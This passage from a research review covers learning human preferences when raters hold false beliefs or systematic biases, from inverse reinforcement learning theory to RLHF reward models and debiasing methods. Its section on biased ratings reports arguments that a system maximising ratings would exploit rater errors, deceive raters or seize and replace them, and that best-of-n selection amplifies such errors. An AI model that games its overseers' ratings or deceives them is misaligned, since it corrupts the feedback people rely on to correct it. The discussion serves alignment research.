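Gong and Zhang's learner knows neither the goal nor the beliefs. A robot performs a series of actions and the person rates each performance. The learner assumes that the person values a weighted sum of known features, works out what the robot ought to do given their own beliefs about it, and rates the robot by how closely it matches. For a performance with n actions, the expected rating is

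highest rating × (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

where each P is the probability that the person would have expected that action. If the highest rating is 5 and the robot takes two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the rating is 5 × √0.16 = 2.

Such ratings can sometimes separate a false belief from an unusual goal. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach the top left corner of a grid quickly, but thinks that its "up" and "down" commands are reversed. In the lower rows they approve of "down", as would someone who understands the commands and wants the robot in the bottom left corner. In the top row, the first person approves only of "left", because they think "down" would push the robot into the wall above it, while the second person still approves of "down".

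Gong and Zhang allow a separate belief for every square and command. Their grid has 49 squares and four commands, so the learner must infer 196 beliefs. Almost any goal could explain the person's behavior if those beliefs were strange enough. The learner therefore also needs initial assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are plausible. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the form of their probability distributions builds in such an assumption.

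Calculating the exact probability of every combination of rewards and beliefs would take too long, so the learner uses *variational inference*. It approximates the exact probabilities with distributions from a simple family. In each round, it draws possible rewards and beliefs from the current distributions, predicts the ratings each combination would produce, and shifts the distributions towards combinations whose predicted ratings were close to the real ones.

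In the simulation, one corner of the grid was worth 5 points and another −5. Some simulated raters thought "up" and "down" were reversed. Others had all four directions wrong and expected "up" to move the robot left, for example. Gong and Zhang compared their learner with three others. The next table gives the distance between what each learner learned and the truth, so lower numbers are better.

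| Learner | Reward, two directions wrong | Reward, four directions wrong | Beliefs, two directions wrong | Beliefs, four directions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.2 | 12.6 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Earlier method that learns both, adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 17.6 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming true beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Standard method, assuming true beliefs | 23.3 | 28.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

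When "up" and "down" were reversed, both learners that assumed the raters' beliefs were true learned rewards that pointed in the opposite direction from the real ones. Learning the beliefs too roughly halved the error in the reward. The remaining error was far from zero, but the method got the relative value of the squares right. The test was favourable because the simulated raters produced ratings the way the learner assumed people do.

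Gong and Zhang also tried the method on real people, who watched a robot fetch coffee. In the rain, the robot could either get wet or use an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. Twelve usable participants saw a humanoid robot, and another 12 saw a wheeled one. The humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee, but participants who saw it rated a spill more likely than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about keeping the robot dry (3.67 against 2.83).

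After each participant had rated seven performances, Gong and Zhang's method recovered both differences. The version that assumed people's beliefs were true got the preference difference backwards, with a higher estimate of how much people cared about keeping the wheeled robot dry. This reversal makes sense because someone who wants the umbrella despite expecting a spill must care a lot about the robot getting wet, but if the model treats the umbrella as fairly safe, much less concern is enough to account for the same rating. The result shows that the method can put two group averages in the right order. With so few people and only a questionnaire to check against, it doesn't show how accurately the method can measure one person's preferences.

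### Learning the bias itself

All these methods specify in advance how the person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn that too, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it to reproduce the behaviour of simulated people in small grid worlds. They gave the simulated people biases such as overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting, but did not specify these biases to the learner.

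The impossibility theorem still applied, so Shah and colleagues needed an assumption to replace the missing model of the bias. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards for some tasks and trained the planner on those first. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people are close to rational. They started with a planner that imitated a rational person, then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together to fit the behaviour. Starting near rationality makes the learner more likely to find a sensible explanation than its reverse, but it would mislead the learner if the person were a consistent inverter, who is as far from rational as possible.

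The results were mixed. Learning how the person plans could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the learning was done with a neural network, which plans less accurately than an exact planning program, and this loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit. A learner that assumes a rough model of the person and plans exactly might therefore do better than one that tries to learn everything.

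### Keeping all feedback open to reinterpretation

Each of these learners has a fixed part that feedback can't correct, such as the list of biases or the rule for producing ratings. Abram Demski proposes removing this restriction in a series of posts called *Pointing at Normativity*. Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) sets out two requirements that are in tension. The system should be able to completely reinterpret any feedback as it learns what people mean, but it should never end up ignoring them.

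Demski's design tries to meet both by interpreting the feedback in rounds. People supply a large pool of candidate AI systems and a simple way to score them that takes feedback literally. A program scores the candidates and picks at random from the best few per cent. The chosen systems then supply the next pool and the next way of scoring, which can consider context and people's remarks. The rounds continue until another would change nothing.

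Suppose a person rates a thousand tomatoes on the faulty screen and then writes, "My screen swaps red and green." The first round of literal scoring might use only the ratings. If the systems it selects can understand the remark, later rounds can reinterpret all the ratings, including those given before the person noticed the fault.

The writer of a newsletter on AI alignment objected in the comments that the first pieces of feedback determine how the system interprets the rest, so an early mistake could teach it to ignore all later corrections. The critic argued that making the order of the feedback irrelevant would remove this risk, but would also prevent the system from using earlier feedback to improve its interpretation of later feedback.

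Demski replied that the system could restart its training whenever new feedback arrived. The first round would take all the feedback so far literally, and later rounds would reinterpret all of it. No piece of feedback would have extra influence just because it came first, and the final interpretation could still be more sophisticated than the initial one. Demski conceded that constant restarts would be impractical and offered them only to show that the dilemma can be avoided in principle. The critic still thought the first round might lock in a bad interpretation, and the two left the question unresolved.

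The critic also doubted that such an elaborate scheme was necessary, arguing that training with a simple, fixed model of feedback could still produce a system that interprets people more carefully, and that developers could correct the model when it failed. Demski answered that a fixed model would break down in a sufficiently capable system. For example, the standard choice model implies that the action people take most often is the one they value most. This is wrong wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices, as they always are with an inverter.

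Demski has doubts about the design too. If one candidate in a million would be catastrophic, picking at random from the best 1 per cent raises the risk to at most one in 10,000. If each further round multiplied that upper limit by 100, it would reach one in 100 after the second round and offer no protection after the third. Demski hopes that the system would also get better at recognising dangerous candidates with each round, but has no proof. A partly trained system might also start ignoring feedback on matters where it was confident that people were mistaken.

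Taking the feedback literally in the first round is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The assumption can be wrong about a great deal, as long as some of the feedback helps the system find the error in later rounds. The person who reports the faulty screen gives this kind of feedback. If the person never discovers the fault, and everything they say agrees with what they saw on the screen, the system may end with the same interpretation it had at the start.

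## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

Suppose the faulty screen swaps red and green on 70 per cent of looks. A learner that trusts every report gets 30 per cent of the colours right, and one that reverses every report gets 70 per cent right. If a warning light came on whenever the screen was swapping colours, a learner could reverse only those reports and get every colour right. If a technician partly repairs the screen, so that it swaps the colours on only 20 per cent of looks, a learner that still reverses every report gets only 20 per cent right.

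| Learner | Right when the screen swaps 70% of the time | Right when it swaps 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every report | 30% | 80% |
| Reverses every report | 70% | 20% |
| Knows when the swap is on | 100% | 100% |

A learner that keeps reversing every report after the screen is repaired is right 20 per cent of the time, and would do far better with no correction. If the warning light is wrong one time in four, a learner that follows it is right 75 per cent of the time, which is better than reversing every report from the original screen but worse than trusting every report from the repaired one.

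*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that starts with a correct model of how a person weighs the evidence, but the model becomes inaccurate as the person learns from experience.

With colours, an anchor item would expose the outdated correction. Preferences are harder to check, so the amount of damage a wrong model can do matters more. Most research on this concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner infers a person's reward from their actions. To do this, the learner needs a model of how people act on their rewards, and no such model will be perfect.

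### A tiny error with a large effect

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that an almost perfect model of the person can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions.

In one example, a person sets a slider between 0 and 1. Their preferences depend on a hidden value θ. People with θ near 0 prefer low settings, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ are about a billion times more likely to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 1 than the learner's model predicts. If that interval is a trillionth of the slider's length, this error affects fewer than one choice in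 a thousand, so the model is almost perfect. But the one choice the learner saw was in the interval, so the learner's estimate of θ is wrong by nearly the whole range.

Hong and colleagues proved that one can construct such a person for any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of observed choices. They also explain that this is unlikely in practice, because the construction puts the quirk exactly at the choices the learner happened to observe. A second sample of the same person's choices would almost certainly not show it.

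### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem is more encouraging, but it needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward explains the person's behaviour best. The other is *strong log-concavity*. If someone plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the possible values of the reward, the curve has to bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. The error in the inferred reward then has a limit:

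average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The first average is over the sets of choices the learner might observe, and the second is over the situations the person gets into. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error.

The limit is loose when c is small, which happens when the person's choices depend only weakly on the reward. Suppose someone has no preference between red and green blocks but picks red 57 per cent of the time because the red block is always nearer. A learner that does not account for distance will infer that red is worth ln(0.57/0.43)/b points more than green, where b is the person's reliability in the standard choice model. That is 0.28 points if b is 1, and 2.8 points if b is 0.1. The bias is equally small in both cases, but a less reliable person would need a much stronger preference to pick red that often.

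Log-concavity rules out actions that become less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. This seems reasonable for simple choices, since raising the value of chocolate won't make a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple grid where moving up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also worked out limits on the divergence for two common biases: misjudging what one's actions will do, and caring too much about the near future. Both limits are proportional to the size of the person's mistake, but the multiplier can be enormous. For wrong beliefs about the effects of actions, it is

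2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

The formula gives 75,000 for five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, as in one of their experiments. It is therefore no guide to the actual size of the error.

In experiments in three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or take a more dangerous route, past lava, to a goal worth 3. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time, but some simulated people thought this happened less often, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. In each world, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the person.

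The results were similar in *Lunar Lander*, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from the way someone flew. Hong and colleagues first used simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished training. They then trained a program to imitate recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They gave the learner a series of models that mixed this imitation with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. The more of the imitation a model contained, the more accurately the learner located the pad. However, every step in this series moved the model straight towards the truth. A developer who corrects one of several biases might not see such steady progress, because two biases can partly cancel each other out.

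### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

The standard choice model treats every mistake as random. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested what happens when mistakes are systematic. Its simulated people were short-sighted, too optimistic, or too confident of controlling chance events, among other biases. One learner was given a correct model of the person's bias, and another used the standard model.

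Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing from them. They tested learners in small, randomly generated worlds with 64 possible rewards, and scored each learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. A learner that ignores the person and considers all 64 rewards equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.2. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong reward, and gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand, scores 6.9.

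In one example, a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a larger one further away. A short-sighted person doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the larger reward, so they walk to the small one. A learner that assumes the person considered both will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the larger one, or more.

In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar failure that develops over time. Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of observing Alice relax, a learner that allows only for random slips becomes very confident that the paper doesn't matter to her. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience, never becomes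 confident that Alice doesn't care.

The learner may not need to know exactly how strong a bias is. Chan and colleagues gave some learners a model of the person with the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and in many cases these learners still did much better than ones that assumed random errors. Some short-sighted simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others gave distant rewards steadily less weight. A learner that mistook one kind for the other still did better than one that assumed random errors. This is probably because a model with the right type of bias gets the direction of the errors right. Similarly, a learner could identify a block from inverted reports with only a rough idea of how often the screen swapped the colours.

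### What a biased person can reveal

If the learner's model is correct, some biases make a person easier to learn from than perfect rationality would. When a rational person always picks red over green, the learner can infer that red is better, but not by how much. If the person instead makes mistakes in the way the standard choice model describes, the learner can also infer the size of the difference, because mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks, rational behaviour gives the learner no information about which of many possible rewards is the true one, while noisy behaviour identifies it completely.

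The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where a driver had to merge into a lane between two cars. There were four possible rewards, so a learner needed 2 bits to identify the right one. The similarity scores in the table come from a second method of inference, and 1 is a perfect score.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Information about the reward | Similarity of inferred and true reward |
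|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.00 bits | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.81 bits | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 0.01 bits | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the reward was, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the reward from watching. The short-sighted drivers merged too, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

In the randomly generated worlds, every bias except a distorted response to gains and losses had some strength at which a learner with the right model of the person did better than it could with a rational person. These people were all simulated, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model to get this benefit. A rough model of the bias often meets the much lower standard of doing better than a learner that assumes the person's mistakes are random.

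### Which mistakes inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

A stricter approach is to ask which mistakes in the model are harmless whatever the person's true reward is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for three common models. The first assumes that people always act optimally. The second, *Boltzmann rationality*, applies the standard choice model to actions, so people take better actions more often. The third, *maximal causal entropy*, assumes that people balance getting reward against keeping their behaviour random.

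| Model | Mistakes that still give the right best plan | Mistakes that still give the right ranking of all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong value of b |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality therefore works fairly well even when it misdescribes the person, if the learner only needs the best plan. But the condition for this excludes inverters, such as the cook who trusts a screen that swaps the colours.

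None of the three models is robust to a mistake about γ, the weight on later rewards, or about what the person's actions do. But this first analysis counted any difference from the right best plan as a failure, however trivial. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the distance between rewards in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, from 0 if they rank all plans the same way to 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They found that even the smallest mistake about γ or the effects of actions rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, the typical distance between unrelated rewards.

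One example involves slippery ground, like the cartoon elf's. Someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Two rewards illustrate the problem, with the signs reversed for moves to the left.

| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Up and right | 1 | 2 |
| Down and right | 1 | 2 |
| Average for a step right on slippery ground | 1 | 1 |
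| Result of a step right on firm ground | 1 | −1 |

A person who thinks the ground is slippery will step right under either reward, so the learner can't tell which reward the person has. But if the ground is actually firm, an agent should go right under reward A and left under reward B. The same problem arises if the person expects to slip only one time in a hundred, but reward B then has to give 199 points for a diagonal move.

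Similar examples exist for mistakes about γ. Suppose a detour gives a person 890 points on the first step and takes away 1,000 on the second. If their γ is 0.89, the two cancel, and the person behaves as if neither existed. An agent that plans with a γ of 0.9 would count the detour as a loss of 10 points. Multiplying both amounts by 100 would make the loss 1,000 points without changing the person's behaviour.

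Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. With b = 1, someone who values red at 0.01 points more than green picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because the same near-tie can occur between values of 10 and 10.01.

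### Accurate predictions and wrong values

A wrong model of a person can still predict most of their behaviour, so a learner can't always detect the error from poor predictions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99 per cent. A learner that chooses between models by accuracy would then pick the wrong reward. It would also predict that the person would carry on with the boring work after someone offered a shortcut to the goal.

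One objection is that real behaviour is richer than this, and that how someone studies for an exam, for example, shows they are working towards something. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as reasonable, but point to the history of language modelling. Linguists had good evidence that sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on that structure predicted the next word less accurately than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

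Steinhardt and Evans also describe a smoker called Bob, who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations, including many that never occur. Yet he may be smoking only because he is addicted. More data of this kind would not help, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave: both explanations predict the same behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to choices people make after careful thought as one possible remedy.

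Accurate predictions are even less reassuring once a system acts on the estimated reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, points out that the estimate must be right for the outputs that training will favour, which may be unlike anything people have rated. The survey recommends methods that penalise outputs for which the estimate is less trustworthy.

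### Why the pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible

Hong and colleagues found that a small mistake about the discount factor γ or the effects of actions has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate found that it can have almost any effect. Both results are correct. They differ because the researchers made different assumptions about which rewards are possible.

Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward, so a single pair like A and B breaks it. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the behaviour best, which excludes such pairs. In their grid worlds, the learner knew everything about the reward except the value of the goal, which it knew was between 1 and 4, so it never had to consider someone who gets 199 points for slipping sideways. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object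 that several rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds.

The two groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which treats valuing red at 0.01 points more than green as almost the same as valuing it at 0.01 points less. Skalse and Abate's measure puts these two valuations as far apart as possible, because they lead to opposite choices.

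The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the learner knows before it starts. Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results may not hold if the learner can rule out enough rewards. For example, if the learner knows that the person values only one event, a mistake about γ no longer changes which plan is best. But it is hard to rule out the strange rewards without also ruling out the true one. Lang and colleagues' guarantee for small errors in the belief matrix similarly depends on prior knowledge, because it requires that the correct matrix leave no ambiguity.

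Newer work follows the same pattern. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in the learned reward, and the bound grows with the error in the estimated beliefs about hidden parts of the world. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning a task. If their choices roughly follow Boltzmann rationality as they learn, the system inferring their preferences can bound its largest error based on how often the person visits each state. If the only assumption is that the person's average performance will approach the best possible, the system can identify their preferred action in each state, but not how they rank the others.

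## Can the correction be applied to the people who rate language models?

The people who rate language models' answers also make systematic errors, but nobody has a confusion matrix for these raters. Their errors vary with the subject, the wording of the answer and the time they have to check it. Researchers disagree about how much harm these errors do in training and whether a learner can correct for them.

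### The dispute over biased ratings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them. Raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings has to include the errors, just as the best prediction of what the person at the faulty screen will call a red block is "green". A system that maximises the predicted rating will seek out cases where people rate something too highly. Yudkowsky adds that a powerful system could get high ratings by deceiving the raters, or by replacing them with something that always approves.

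The regularity that worries Yudkowsky also makes correction possible, since a learner can undo regular errors if it knows the rule they follow. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal that rule, so the learner needs other evidence of where raters go wrong.

A milder objection is that the errors may not matter much. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between the alignment researchers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre asks why a reward estimate that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that a small error is harmless if it is small everywhere, but thinks that ratings are often very far from what people want. His everyday examples include a day at a theme park, where queues might take up 95 per cent of the time but only 30 per cent of the memory.

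Even a rare error matters if a system picks the highest-rated answer from enough drafts. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a mistake that makes it look better than any correct answer. A system that produces a single draft makes this mistake 1 per cent of the time, but one that produces 500 and picks the draft with the highest predicted rating makes it about 99 per cent of the time, because the chance that at least one draft contains the mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

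Tyre doubts that training would produce a system that pursues ratings so single-mindedly. Raters would heavily penalise a system that tried to seize simulated raters, and the system might learn simple rules, such as not hurting people, before it had a detailed model of where its ratings come from. Wentworth replies that a system with such a model could distinguish simulated raters from real ones. It would get a bad rating for seizing the simulated raters, but not for seizing the real ones.

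Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's claim about ratings only describes what happens if a system optimises hard for them. It leaves open whether training creates such a system. Much of the disagreement is about that question, and measuring raters' errors more accurately wouldn't settle it.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one researcher mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's point but found it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit errors in the oversight. Another accepted the literal claim but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

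### What experiments with wrong labels show

The best evidence that errors do little harm comes from neural networks that learn from mostly wrong labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each picture comes with one correct label and 20 labels picked at random from the ten digits. On average, the correct digit gets 3 of the 21 labels and every other digit gets 2, and that small lead is enough for the network to learn from.

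*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) tested errors with a pattern as well as random labels, which are easier to handle. In one version, the most frequent wrong label was the one most easily confused with the right one. Networks still learned well as long as the correct label remained the most likely by at least a small margin.

That condition limits how far the result applies to raters. A network that learns the most common label will learn the wrong one wherever most people are wrong, and Yudkowsky's argument is about those cases. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) has a similar limit, because its proof covers only errors that are equally likely to produce any wrong label. The paper leaves errors that depend on the category or the item to future work. It conjectures that methods that use the unreliably labelled data, for example to estimate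 the structure of the errors, will do better than methods that ignore those data.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers ran a closer test. They used a small language model in place of a human rater and trained larger models on its labels. The larger models became more accurate than the small one, so they had not copied all its mistakes. But they copied many more when the mistakes were easy to predict, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

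Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from its earlier behaviour. In a 2020 experiment with summaries, OpenAI researchers found that loosening this limit improved the summaries at first and then made them worse, while the predicted ratings kept rising. Human raters judged the summaries, so the experiment could reveal errors in the predictions but not errors that the raters shared.

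### What reward models reward

Some rater errors disappear when people compare answers instead of scoring them. A rater who takes a point off every answer still prefers the same one. But a rater who gives long answers an extra point may prefer a different one, and a *reward model*, a program trained to predict people's choices, can learn the same bias.

According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to its correctness. The paper traces much of the problem to raters' cognitive biases and limited knowledge and resources.

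*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured what one reward model had learned from 160,800 human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. The comparisons were meant to teach it to prefer helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, and *SEAL* estimated how much each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same.

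Before training on these comparisons, the model subtracted 0.85 points for harmlessness and added 1.40 for eloquence. Afterwards, it added 2.09 for harmlessness and 0.81 for eloquence. Training on human choices therefore improved the balance, but eloquence still earned about two fifths as much as harmlessness. When Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the reward model often disagreed with people more.

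In 26 per cent of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. The next table shows how often the reward model's choices matched the human choices before and after training, and how often GPT-4 Turbo's choices did.

| When the reward model agreed with the person | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo also agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
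| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model often failed to agree with people in the same cases, although different developers had trained the two models. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to unclear or noisy comparisons. The people may have chosen badly, or the two models may share a bias. We can't tell which from the figures, for the same reason that three people's agreement about coloured blocks couldn't show which of them had the faulty screen.

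### Why one flip rate isn't enough

The simplest correction assumes that raters choose the wrong answer with a fixed probability r. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan built this assumption into *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their *robust DPO* uses the corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2013, with raters' choices in place of labels. It works well when raters make random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, but not when their errors depend on what the answers say.

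Suppose raters comparing a right answer with a wrong one choose the right answer 90 per cent of the time if the wrong one sounds hesitant, but only 30 per cent of the time if it sounds confident. If both situations are equally common, the overall error rate, r, is 40 per cent. When a share p of raters choose the right answer, the correction estimates that the share who would have chosen it without errors is (p − r)/(1 − 2r).

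| How the wrong answer sounds | Raters who choose the right answer | Corrected with r = 0.4 | Corrected with separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 250% | 100% |
| Confident | 30% | −50% | 100% |

The impossible percentages show that a single rate doesn't fit the data. The correction also makes the preference for confident wrong answers look stronger than in the raw data. No other rate below one half would reverse that preference, because (p − r)/(1 − 2r) is above one half exactly when p is. A rate above one half would reverse it, but would also reverse the correct preference in the hesitant cases.

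Giving each rater a separate rate doesn't help if the same people make both kinds of choice. The learner needs rates that depend on the answers, here 0.1 for hesitant wrong answers and 0.7 for confident ones.

### Varying the trust in each judgement

At a workshop, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed adjusting the standard choice model to account for how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match what that person really values. They tested this where raters were likely to be unreliable, and the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

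*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that this approach estimates how difficult the situation is and ignores which answer the person chose. It would therefore discount people who avoid a common mistake along with those who make it. The paper's example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A learner should trust someone who gets this right more than someone who gets it wrong.

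Their method varies b, the reliability number in the choice model, from one judgement to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The method then sets

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which b falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, b is 0.98 if D is 0.1 and 0.02 if D is 0.9. Judgements with a low b have little influence on the reward model.

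Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. They paired the right answer to each question with a typical biased answer, which simulated raters usually preferred. The judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. For some biases it was an inverter, tending to pick the wrong answer as the less biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias as anchor items to find these cases, then reversed the judge's scores there. After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82 per cent of pairs.

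They then trained a language model with the resulting rewards and tested how often it answered new questions correctly. Without this training, it was correct 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Right judgements to biased ones in training | Accuracy with b = 1 for every judgement | Accuracy with varying b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of b, from 0.1 to 0.9, did no better when biased judgements outnumbered right ones by three to one. A fixed b scales the rewards without changing their order. At that ratio, the right answer gets the higher reward only if b is more than three times as high for a right judgement as for a biased one. At five to one, b has to be more than five times as high, which helps to explain why accuracy fell.

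The benefit depended on how accurate the judge was. For the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher with a varying b than with a fixed one. For the four where the judge was less than 55 per cent accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. In a separate calculation, Horter and colleagues added noise to the judge's scores and found that the changes in b still helped more than they harmed when the judge was right only 57 per cent of the time. They did not train a model on those noisy scores.

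The test also favoured the method because one answer in each pair was right and the other was biased. A judge that could tell which was more biased had in effect found the right answer without the raters. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can protect training from errors it recognises, but it shows little about what would happen on questions the judge can't answer. A second test used GPT-5.2 as the judge on 205 questions. The judge was 98 per cent accurate, but only 21 questions were left for testing, too few to establish that training had improved the model.

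Because b is always positive, the method can ignore a biased judgement but never reverse it. Reversing such judgements would have recovered the right answer in these experiments, but it would be riskier with real raters, since someone swayed by confidence will sometimes choose a confident answer that is also correct.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model decide which human preferences to discount. They reply that their method applies only to biases that psychologists have long studied. That defence is stronger for the Linda puzzle, which has a right answer, than for questions of taste or value.

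### Using foundation models to represent beliefs

Using a judge to score a rater's bias gives an estimate of how far to trust the rater, but not of what the rater believed. Lang and Forré propose representing the beliefs themselves with *foundation models*, large neural networks trained on broad data. When such a network processes a text or video, it produces a long list of numbers, its internal activations. Lang and Forré would use these numbers as the features in their theory of beliefs, so nobody would have to list what people care about.

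The proposal needs two versions of the network. One reads a full record of what happened and represents the true features. The other represents the features that the rater believes are present. The learner first finds a list of rewards, R, that predicts the ratings from the second network's activations:

rating = believed features × R

It then applies the same rewards to the first network's activations:

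value = true features × R

Each formula multiplies every feature by its reward and adds the results. For the robot hand that seemed to hold a ball, the second network should represent a grasped ball, so the approval would count towards grasping. The first network would represent an empty hand, so hovering in front of the ball would earn no reward for grasping.

Building the network that represents beliefs is the most speculative step. For a rater whose only problem is missing information, Lang and Forré suggest giving an ordinary foundation model just what the rater saw. This means training the reward model on the incomplete logs or videos the rater saw, then giving it the full record when it evaluates the agent. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gets the full record from the start.

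If the rater has all the information but misunderstands it, the paper suggests telling the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or training it to do so. Another option is to use a version of the network from partway through training, which might miss some of the same things a person does.

Telling a network to imitate a mistaken rater may change only what it writes, and its activations might still represent the truth. Lang and Forré cite evidence that a network's activations can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the network's output is false. On the other hand, they cite a network trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose activations helped to predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

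The theory also requires a fixed weighted sum that converts the network's activations into the features people use. Earlier research partly supports this, because *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a network's activations into simpler parts, have found many recognisable concepts that can be calculated with such a sum.

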